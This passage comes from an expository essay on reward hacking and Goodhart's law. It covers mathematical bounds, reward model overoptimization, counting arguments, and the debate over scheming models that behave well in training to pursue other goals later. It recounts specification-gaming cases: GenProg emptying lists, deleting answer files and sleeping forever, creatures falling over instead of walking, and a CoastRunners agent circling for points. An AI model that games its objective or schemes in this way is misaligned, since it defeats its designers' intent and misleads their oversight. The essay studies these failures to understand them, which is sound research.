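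*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also judges a proxy by its optimal policy, but compares that policy with the best possible one. The paper points out that a proxy can lead to very poor behaviour and yet need corrections to only a few transitions (individual steps from one state to another) before its optimal policy is a good one. The repaired proxy would usually still be hackable by the strict definition, because it would still rank some policies wrongly, but these errors would matter little if the optimizer settled on the right policy.

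Using a base policy also makes it possible to prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.175. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, and the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy is therefore more trustworthy when it comes from a smaller change in behaviour.

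In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) improve on this bound by working out the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example with χ² at 0.36, their bound guarantees an improvement of about 0.20. But both results apply only to policies whose every action is one the base policy sometimes takes. Liu and colleagues explain that the correlation doesn't limit the true reward for other actions, so it could be arbitrarily bad. This is a serious gap, because many exploits involve behaviour nobody had tried before. For example, people hardly ever stop on a slip road for good, so a record of normal driving would contain almost no evidence of what happens when cars do.

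## Does harder optimization of an imperfect objective always end badly?

A proxy and the true reward nearly always disagree about some policies, but for the thesis to hold universally, stronger optimization must also lead to those policies. Pan and colleagues tested this with increasingly large networks, and the true reward dropped for five of their nine proxies. Others have since varied the optimization pressure on thousands of proxies and worked out conditions under which the true reward will or won't drop.

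### Why the path can turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as Skalse and colleagues do, as a point in space whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The policies at the corners always take the same action in a given state.

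A reward function is a direction through this solid, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how imperfect the proxy is. At 0° the two rank every policy identically. At 90° a step in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged, and beyond 90° it lowers the true reward.

Suppose an optimizer starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually it reaches a face of the polytope, which represents a limit on behaviour, such as an action that the policy never takes and so can't take less often. The optimizer then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest,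 which may raise or lower the true reward.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy harder can undo early gains in the true reward or add to them. For example, a walker in a field might follow a proxy that rewards every metre gained to the north, while the true reward counts metres gained in the direction 60° east of north. Walking ten metres due north adds 10 to the proxy and 5 to the true reward. The walker then meets a slanting wall and can only get further north by following it 60° west of north. Another ten metres adds 5 to the proxy but subtracts 5 from the true reward, returning it to its starting value. If the true reward's direction had been only 20° east of north, the same walk would have added 9.4 to the true reward before the wall and another 1.7 along it.

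Karwowski and colleagues show that a wall can cause a drop in the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall, which is 30° in this example. They also prove that the proxy's gain per step never increases along the steepest route. Later walls are therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which makes a drop more likely as the pressure rises. Stronger optimization can thus expose the flaw in an objective without any bug or trick, but a drop is not inevitable. A path can reach its final corner without turning against the true reward, and a wall that slants the other way would have steered the walker towards it.

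### How often the true reward fell

To see how often paths turn in practice, Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small decision problems:

- grids with sides of up to 14 squares, some with a cliff that the agent could slip over;
- problems with up to 512 states, in which each action led to randomly chosen destinations;
- branching trees up to nine levels deep.

In each problem they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and made ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so the proxies ranged from near-copies of the true reward to functions almost unrelated to it.

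They varied the optimization pressure by giving the policy a bonus for acting randomly and then reducing the bonus. As the bonus falls from large to almost zero, the policy goes from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy. A second method, which makes better actions steadily more probable, gave similar results.

In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "common (albeit not universal)". On this evidence, the claim that harder optimization always ends badly is false for optimizers of the strength tested. These were close to the strongest possible, because a computer can solve problems this small almost perfectly. The usual defence, that a stronger optimizer would have found the loophole, is therefore weak here.

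The figure of 19.3% is harder to use as a rate, partly because no person wrote these rewards. Someone who writes a proxy has the goal in mind, which should make the angle between the proxy and the true reward smaller than it would be by chance, but people also tend to leave out the same things, such as whatever is difficult to measure. The researchers also chose the mix of angles, and proxies further from the true reward led to larger drops, so a different mix would have given a different percentage. The 30,400 points are not all independent trials either, since they count each proxy once for each way of setting the optimization pressure, and ten proxies share each problem.

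A "drop" here means any fall from the peak, and small falls were much more common than large ones. In follow-up experiments that varied the number of states, the average drop was 2% to 3% of the distance between the worst policy and the best. But a result without a drop isn't necessarily good, because a true reward that rises slightly from a random policy's level and stays low also counts as a success by this measure.

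The follow-up experiments also tested what makes drops worse. Shortsighted agents had smaller drops. As γ, the weight an agent gives to later rewards, rose from 0 to 1, the average drop roughly tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, although γ explained only about 1% of the variation. The number of states had no clear effect. Amodei and colleagues had expected reward hacking to become more common in more complex environments. These results don't support that prediction, but they don't refute it either, because a random problem with 500 states is large but lacks the sensors, software and people that make real environments complicated.

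Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward drops. The designer estimates the largest angle θ that might separate the proxy from the true reward, and stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in open ground. In the field example, the gain along the wall is 0.5 per metre. A designer who thinks the angle could be as large as 60° stops at the wall, because 0.5 is below sin 60°, which is 0.87. One who is sure the angle is at most 20° can carry on, because sin 20° is 0.34.

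With the correct angle, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. But it also gave up an average of about 10% of the true reward in the random problems and 44% on the grids with a cliff. In these problems, optimizing the wrong objective to the end was usually better for the true goal than stopping at the first sign of a possible drop. The rule suits cases where a drop would be unacceptable, and it needs a reliable estimate of the angle.

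### Scores that are part error

Optimization can also work by selection, when a procedure scores many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose that

score = goal + error,

where "goal" is the candidate's true value and "error" is everything else that affects the score. Let the two be independent, and let each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected goal of a candidate with score m is then m/2. A candidate that scores 6 has an expected goal of 3, and the other 3 points are luck. Anyone who took the score at face value would be disappointed, but the candidate is still far better than average, and one that scores 8 is probably better again.

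In general, the goal accounts for a share of the score equal to

Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for normally distributed errors. If the error's variance is 4 instead of 1, the share falls to a fifth, and a score of 6 gives an expected goal of 1.2. A noisier score slows progress without reversing it.

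The shape of the error's distribution matters more than its variance. Under the bell curve, large values are so rare that a total of 6 is most likely the sum of two fairly large parts. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are much more common, and a very large total usually comes from a single extreme part. The last column of the table uses an error with the same mean and variance as before, but the heavy-tailed density 2 / (π(1 + x²)²).

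| Score | Expected goal with normal error | Expected goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, selecting for a higher score helps until the score reaches about 3. After that, a higher score mostly indicates a larger error, and the expected value of the goal falls back towards 0, the average for a candidate picked at random.

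Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this contrast is general when the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to its starting average as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit. Strong selection on an imperfect score therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Even the failure is milder than the name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests, because the expected result is no worse than with no selection.

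Kwa and colleagues also show that keeping a system close to its original behaviour may not help when errors have heavy tails. Suppose a language model gives its usual answers 99.5% of the time, and the other 0.5% of the time gives answers that are scored 1,000 points too high. Its average score rises by 5 points, although its behaviour has hardly changed and its answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they think training would more likely find a different one.

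### Strong, weak and benign

Two papers give names to the possible outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They judge this by the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form and define all of them mainly by where the goal ends up:

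| Form | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative among top scorers, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score stops being informative among top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum |

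The example with normal error is benign. Nearly all candidates that score above 6 are only just above it, so small differences in score are a poor guide to which is best, but as a group they are excellent. The heavy-tailed example is strong by the earlier definition, because the goal falls as the score rises, and weak by the later one, because the goal ends at its average rather than its minimum. A claim that optimization leads to a "strong" Goodhart effect can therefore mean either that the goal declines from a peak or that it ends at its worst possible value.

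The outcome also depends on the goal's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both tails follow power laws and the goal's is heavier, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1, so the score becomes an excellent guide to the best candidates. When the error's tail is heavier, the correlation turns negative. They also warn against relying on a high correlation measured before optimization. Their rough rule for errors with thick tails is that a correlation of 0.99 is enough to safely select the top 14% of candidates, but not a smaller group. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

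### When the error depends on the goal

The reassuring results assume that errors are distributed the same way for good and bad candidates. Kwa and colleagues think that real systems probably violate this assumption, and they give an example of what can then go wrong. Goal values follow the standard normal distribution. Candidates with goal values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error has no heavy tail and averages zero at every goal value. Yet a candidate that scores 6 is about 300,000 times more likely to be mediocre with a lucky error than to be excellent, so stricter selection keeps picking mediocre candidates.

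Dependence between the error and the goal can make the outcome even worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most likely where the goal is worst. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur where the goal is low, and the goal falls towards its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the rule that lighter tails are safer has exceptions.

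But dependence isn't always harmful. If goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They prove this for a goal with a larger variance than the error. The fraction is then positive whatever the covariance, so the outcome is benign and does not peak and then get worse.

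In some of the classical exploits, the error in the score seems to depend on the behavior being scored. The overflow in Feldt's simulator occurred only when a program braked with enormous force, so the most dangerous programs received the largest errors. An independent error, even a heavy-tailed one, would have inflated the scores of gentle and violent braking alike. In practice, it therefore matters which behaviors a new objective scores wrongly, as well as how large its errors can get.

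### Over-optimized reward models

The best-known measurements of this kind come from language models. Developers often train these using a reward model that has learned from human choices, as with the robot hand. Human judgements are expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check every result against the gold model.

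They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

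d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at a distance of α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had results only for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, which suits the general thesis well. Still, a formula with a positive β makes every curve fall eventually, so the fit supports a decline only within the range tested.

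Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They expected the larger model to over-optimize faster, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. It also gained less from optimization. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks found exploits that smaller ones missed. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so their result can't prove much, but it suggests that an optimizer's capability and how hard it optimizes the objective are separate kinds of strength and may have different effects. Better proxies helped more clearly, since reward models that were larger or trained on more data led to higher gold scores.

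Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Heavy-tailed errors could, but when Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, they found mostly light-tailed scores. That suggests the errors are light-tailed too but doesn't prove it, and Gao and colleagues' models may have been different. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so the answers the proxy overrates also tend to be bad.

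An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how little this takes. A model gives one of three answers, with these properties:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On ordinary output, the proxy's correlation with true quality is about 0.88, but it scores the worst answer, C, slightly above the best, A. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average to 0.84, mainly because A scores above B. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 with the same proxy lowers it to 0.47, because C is rare but usually appears at least once among that many answers.

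Later work has both extended and limited Gao and colleagues' result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, so the decline isn't limited to one training method. Correcting for a known flaw, the preference for longer answers, did not solve the problem. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and others in which the curve can take four shapes when a proxy selects among a model's answers: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee any one of these. For example, a proxy that gives every answer the same number of extra points still ranks the answers correctly.

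Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the gain from optimization in a simplified model, in which the true values of answers are normally distributed. If K is the permitted divergence from the original model, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt and σ the standard deviation of true quality, the gain is at most

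σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and the limit rises slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

This limit explains why extra pressure eventually stops helping, but it doesn't imply that extra pressure does harm. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the optimized policy can keep a gain of the same general order however large K becomes, if the comparisons, starting policy and proxy are suitably chosen. A proxy learned from limited data can therefore run out of useful information without leading the optimizer to bad answers. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest, however, that proxies learned from ordinary training data often don't behave this well.

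### What the universal version has to assume

Some recent work still describes the decline as inevitable. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that stronger optimization "systematically forces" a policy towards behaviour that the proxy cannot evaluate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the results about tails to argue for a limit on how far anyone should optimize general-purpose AI. Such a limit may be prudent, but the claim that decline is inevitable depends on assumptions that the mathematical results don't establish.

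In the geometric picture, the universal version has to assume that the angle between proxy and true reward is always large enough for some wall to turn the path. This is false for problems with finitely many states and actions. The polytope then has finitely many corners, and a proxy's best policy is at one of them. If the true reward has a single best policy, a proxy that points in almost the same direction has the same one, as with the cleaning robot whose proxy gave the kitchen 1% too much weight. The universal version could be limited to objectives that are imperfect enough to rule out such proxies, but someone would then have to specify how imperfect that is for a given task.

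When optimization means selecting the highest-scoring candidate, the argument that harder optimization ends badly requires either that the error has a heavier tail than the goal or that large errors fall mainly on bad candidates. It also requires enough candidates for selection to reach those errors. In the example with three possible answers, 100 samples were enough, but if answer C had a probability of one in a billion, picking the best of 100 would have been almost perfectly safe.

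Proponents can reply that the harmful conditions are typical of the real world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a deployed system changes its surroundings, and that the resulting feedback loops are a known source of power laws. They simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has shown. The measure underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the program, the best achieved 56,539 on the true goal, and the version with the highest measured score achieved 986. They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real systems, since they chose the flaw themselves. But the flaw was an ordinary modelling mistake, and a designer who checked only the overall correlation would have missed it.

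Putting a limit on the score keeps any single error from being enormous. Kwa and colleagues confirm that this prevents their catastrophic case but add that it can distort the objective in a new way. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

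## Do unintended solutions outnumber intended ones?

The effect of harder optimization on the true goal depends on which candidates the objective overrates. A simpler argument for the general thesis, the *counting argument*, relies only on how many such candidates there are. Many different behaviours satisfy a written objective, but few of them are what the designer wanted, so a behaviour that scores well is probably unintended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* supports the first step with *equivalence classes*, groups of behaviours that a proxy scores alike. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one fall into the same class if the checker tests only the final answer.

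### Counting the ways to pass a sorting test

GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. This case is small enough that we can count the intended and unintended solutions. GenProg scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes, and Lehman and colleagues report that these tests checked only whether the output was in order.

Suppose that every input is a list of three numbers, each of them 1, 2 or 3. There are 27 such lists. Suppose also that the output can be any list of up to three of these numbers, which makes 40 possible outputs. Of these, 20 are in order: the empty list, three lists of one number, six of two and ten of three. A *function*, in the mathematical sense, assigns one output to each input. It passes the test if it assigns any of the 20 ordered lists to each of the 27 inputs, so the number of functions that pass is

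20^27 ≈ 1.3 × 10^35.

Only one of them sorts. Anyone who picked a passing function at random would have practically no chance of getting it.

A second test could require the output to contain the same items as the input. Only one ordered list meets that condition for each input, so the number of passing functions would drop from 1.3 × 10^35 to one. Because one added condition can remove a vast number of wrong solutions, the number that a loose objective admits doesn't show how hard the objective is to repair.

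Other conditions would have ruled out far fewer functions. Requiring the output to be as long as the input leaves 10^27 functions, including one that always returns 1, 1, 1. A test suite rarely covers every input. If the two good tests check only 20 of the 27 inputs, a function can return any of the 40 lists for each of the other seven, and about 164 billion functions pass.

This count of input-output functions leaves out GenProg's other exploits. In one, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers. In another project, the fitness function limited processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program does no computing. Neither exploit is an input-output function, since deleting a file is not an output and a program that sleeps forever produces none. The second sorting test therefore leaves a single solution only if we count input-output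 functions and ignore exploits like these.

### Functions, programs and near misses

Counting programs instead of functions gives a different answer. Imagine a language in which every program has four instructions, and each instruction is "sort the list", "empty the list" or "do nothing". Of the 81 possible programs, 80 pass the original test for order, and the one that fails does nothing four times. Of the 80 that pass, 65 empty the list at some point and so return an empty list. The other 15 sort correctly.

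| What is counted | Number that pass the test for order | Share that sort correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All functions from inputs to outputs | 1.3 × 10^35 | Practically zero |
| Programs of four instructions | 80 | 19% |
| Functions that those programs compute | 2 | 50% |

The test and the intended goal are the same in every row. Lengthening the programs from four instructions to ten lowers the share that sort correctly to 1.7%, because a longer program has more chances to empty the list. If the language had no instruction for emptying a list, every program that passed would be correct.

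The result also depends on what counts as a high score. With both good tests applied to all 27 inputs, only one function gets full marks. If 26 out of 27 is good enough, 1,054 functions qualify, and at 25 the number is about 535,000. All but one of these are wrong on at least one input, so they would count as unintended in a counting argument. But a function that sorts 26 lists out of 27 is a slightly faulty sorter, and Krakovna's definition of gaming excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal, so a count of unintended solutions can consist mostly of near misses.

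### From "most" to "probably"

Even an agreed count of solutions doesn't give a probability by itself. The step from "most high scorers are unintended" to "this one probably is" relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we know of no reason to favour any. The principle works for lottery tickets because the draw is designed to give each ticket the same chance. It fails when there are several natural ways to divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that a coarse enough division makes any event 50% likely, since either it happens or it doesn't.

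*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the trouble. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. If we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If both ends are random points on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If the chord crosses a random radius at right angles, at a random point along it, the probability is 1/2.
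- If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all possibilities of some kind as equally likely. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post argues that the same is true of the question of which goals a trained AI will have.

A commenter under the post objects that friendly goals will take up a tiny part of any space of goals we choose unless we deliberately build them in, so the choice of space hardly matters. The reply is that this is "just a counting argument about counting arguments". The sorting example gives the objection some support, though. The correct solution became common only in a language that had sorting built in as an instruction, which is the kind of help the commenter has in mind. We can't determine whether training provides such help by listing possible solutions,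 so we would have to examine training itself.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments with one that creationists use. Creationists count the possible arrangements of a protein, find that hardly any work, and conclude that a working one could not arise by chance. But evolution doesn't have to find one by chance, because it builds on earlier successes. The comparison is only partly fair, because selection explains how a search finds high-scoring solutions among countless failures, whereas the argument about gaming concerns which of the high-scoring solutions the search will find.

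The discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety* includes an example from evolution. Very few of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that exist, because the process that produced intelligence often favoured legs too. A search for high scores may likewise favour some high-scoring solutions over others, and these could be either the intended ones or the exploits.

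### The overfitting objection

The best-known dispute about counting concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaws well during training so it can pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, a model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to score well. So there are "more" schemers, and we should expect training to select one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing but admits that it isn't very rigorous.

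Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network trains on 992 problems that each add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and nearly all of them give nonsense for the remaining problems. By the counting argument, practically every trained network should *overfit* badly, meaning that it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. But networks trained on this task do learn to solve problems they have not seen.

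Networks can also represent the bad solutions easily. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training found a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly, even though the bad networks' parameters were often close to that network's.

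Evan Hubinger, who has defended a counting argument about deceptive models, objected in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose that some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while infinitely many others pass through the same points and differ elsewhere. But a computer runs programs, and many programs compute the line, since anyone can pad the shortest one with comments or useless code.

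Suppose a program fills 1,000 bits of memory. If the rule for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2^900 settings of the memory draw the line. If a table of the data points takes 500 bits, only 500 are left, so at most 2^500 settings work by looking up that table, whatever they do between the points. Settings that use the rule therefore outnumber those that use the table by a factor of at least 2^400. Counted this way, the argument implies that learning succeeds.

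Hubinger had already linked counting to simplicity in an earlier talk, which a commenter quotes. Picking out a class of models takes fewer *bits*, or yes-or-no choices, when the class has many members. Picking out the correct function from the 1.3 × 10^35 that pass the sorting test would take about 117 bits, but picking out a correct program from the 80 in the small language would take only 2.4. The dispute is about this difference. Opponents in the thread replied that we may learn nothing about neural networks from reasoning about idealized computers, and Hubinger agreed that he had no conclusive proof that deception is likely.

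Belrose and Pope's positive claim is also open to question. They write that deep learning must be strongly biased towards the generalizations people want, or it would not be economically useful. A commenter replies that people have learned to predict how networks will generalize, and that when a network goes wrong they collect more varied data and retrain it. Useful networks are partly the result of those corrections, much as the Lego arm stacked its bricks only after its reward was corrected.

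### Does training resemble a random draw?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured which solutions neural networks find when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This standard training method repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. They compared these solutions with those found by drawing all the parameters at random and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. Hardly any random networks would pass, so they estimated the results of this sampling with a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

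In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd. Mingard and colleagues then recorded how each network labelled 100 new digits. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, ways to label them, and a network of this size could produce any of these while still labelling every training example correctly. Yet the same few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of SGD's results and 90% of the lottery's. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the new digits on average, and the random ones 1.61%. Only about one in 10^25 possible labellings has three errors or fewer, so picking a labelling uniformly at random would almost never produce one.

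Counting functions gave a wildly wrong prediction of what training would find, but counting parameter settings came close, so this result supports only the second kind of counting argument. Some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others, and those functions tend to be simple. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which would account for the difference. In a neural network the parameters determine the function, so by this rule we should count parameter settings. Belrose and Pope reject the proposal, but it agrees well with what Mingard and colleagues found. In their experiments, the researchers also didn't need to assume equal ignorance about the parameters, because they chose the distribution from which they drew them.

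Some theory connects training to random sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) showed that a random sampler of this general type settles near a given solution with a probability proportional to the solution's *evidence*, which is roughly the amount of parameter space around it that fits the data well. SGD would do the same if the noise in its steps were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. Real training doesn't meet that condition exactly, and Mingard and colleagues found smaller differences that depended on settings such as the number of examples used in each step.

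Their tasks were also very different from the conditions in which gaming occurs. The networks sorted digits, clothes, film reviews and radar signals into two classes, the training labels were correct, and the new examples came from the same source as the old ones. In most runs, training stopped once the network made no errors, so all the solutions compared had the same score.

A preference for simple solutions can also favour an exploit. With the digits, it favoured the intended rule because that rule was simpler than memorizing examples. But returning an empty list is simpler than any method of sorting, and Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing what the researcher wanted. Another case comes up in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin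 in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. When they moved the coin to a random place in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for it. Innumerable strange rules would also have fitted the mixed episodes, but the agent learned none of them. The only serious alternative to the intended rule was another simple rule, and a little extra data was enough to exclude it.

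### When numbers matter

Whether exploits outnumber intended solutions matters most when both score equally, as in the sorting test. If one exploit scores higher than everything else, a thorough enough search will find it, however rare it is. For example, if 999 of 1,000 candidates do what the designer wants and score up to 10, and the last is a hack that scores 11, a search that examines all of them and keeps the best will always choose the hack. Feldt's brake programs were closer to this situation than to the sorting test, since programs that braked as intended still lost marks on a difficult task, while the overflow removed the penalties. The general thesis therefore doesn't require unintended solutions to be in the majority, and the addition problems show that a majority wouldn't be enough to establish it.

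A large number of possible goals can also matter even if training doesn't pick among them at random. Carlsmith argues that if very many goals would motivate scheming, one of them is probably close to whatever goal a model has partway through training, so a small change could produce it. He doesn't consider this decisive, because training has usually moved the model close to the intended goal as well. For example, a model meant to collect gold coins may have learned to collect any round gold object. Changing that goal to collecting gold coins is at least as small a step as changing it to wanting round gold objects for all time.

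GenProg started with a sorting program that usually worked and altered it piece by piece. The repair it found therefore depended on which alterations it tried first and how they scored on the tests, and was not a random draw from any of the sets in the table.

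## Why are exploits often easier to reach than the intended solution?

Like GenProg, most optimizers start with a candidate solution, make small changes and keep those that raise the score. A solution is *easy to reach* if such a search is likely to find it early, whatever its score. The search can therefore end on an exploit that scores lower than the intended solution, if it finds the exploit first and no small change from there raises the score.

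How often strong optimizers find loopholes depends partly on how often an exploit is easier to reach than the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues emphasize simplicity, which is one of several things that can make an exploit easier to reach, but some exploits are not simple.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved some of his block creatures to travel over land, scoring each on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

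Walking is hard to evolve because several things have to work together. A creature with legs but no rhythm goes nowhere, so selection has little to build on. Falling needs no brain, and each small increase in height raises the score. As a rough illustration, a rigid column 10 metres tall moves its centre about 5 metres sideways when it topples, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A column of 11 metres averages 0.55. A search can therefore build a tall body block by block without ever having to accept a lower score.

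The advantage of falling depended on the length of the trial, because a creature can fall only once. Over 100 seconds, the same 10-metre column would average 0.05 metres per second, slower than a clumsy walker. Sims kept the short trial but let each creature collapse before he began to measure its speed. He also patched the simulator bugs that other creatures had exploited. Evolution then found many physically valid ways of moving, which had been available from the start but were harder to reach than the exploits.

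How easily a search reaches a solution also depends on how candidates are encoded. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels. In the textbook method for approaching a light, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the light in a series of slight turns. Many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning in loops instead. Watson and Ficici worked out that a huge range of connection strengths produces spinning, whereas only a tiny part of the possible range gives the delicate balance that the textbook method needs.

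Spinning was a good solution. The robots reached the light, even at motor speeds where the textbook method failed, and were less likely to get stuck in corners. The same mechanism that favours exploits can therefore also favour legitimate solutions that nobody had in mind. If evolution had started with a ready-made instruction to turn towards the brighter side, the textbook method would probably have been the easier one to find.

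### Rewards that come early and often

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players.

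The targets were part of the game's own scoring, which OpenAI adopted unchanged, but Krakovna and colleagues treat them as a badly designed shaping reward. They worked the same way, since the agent could earn points from them early and then earn them again.

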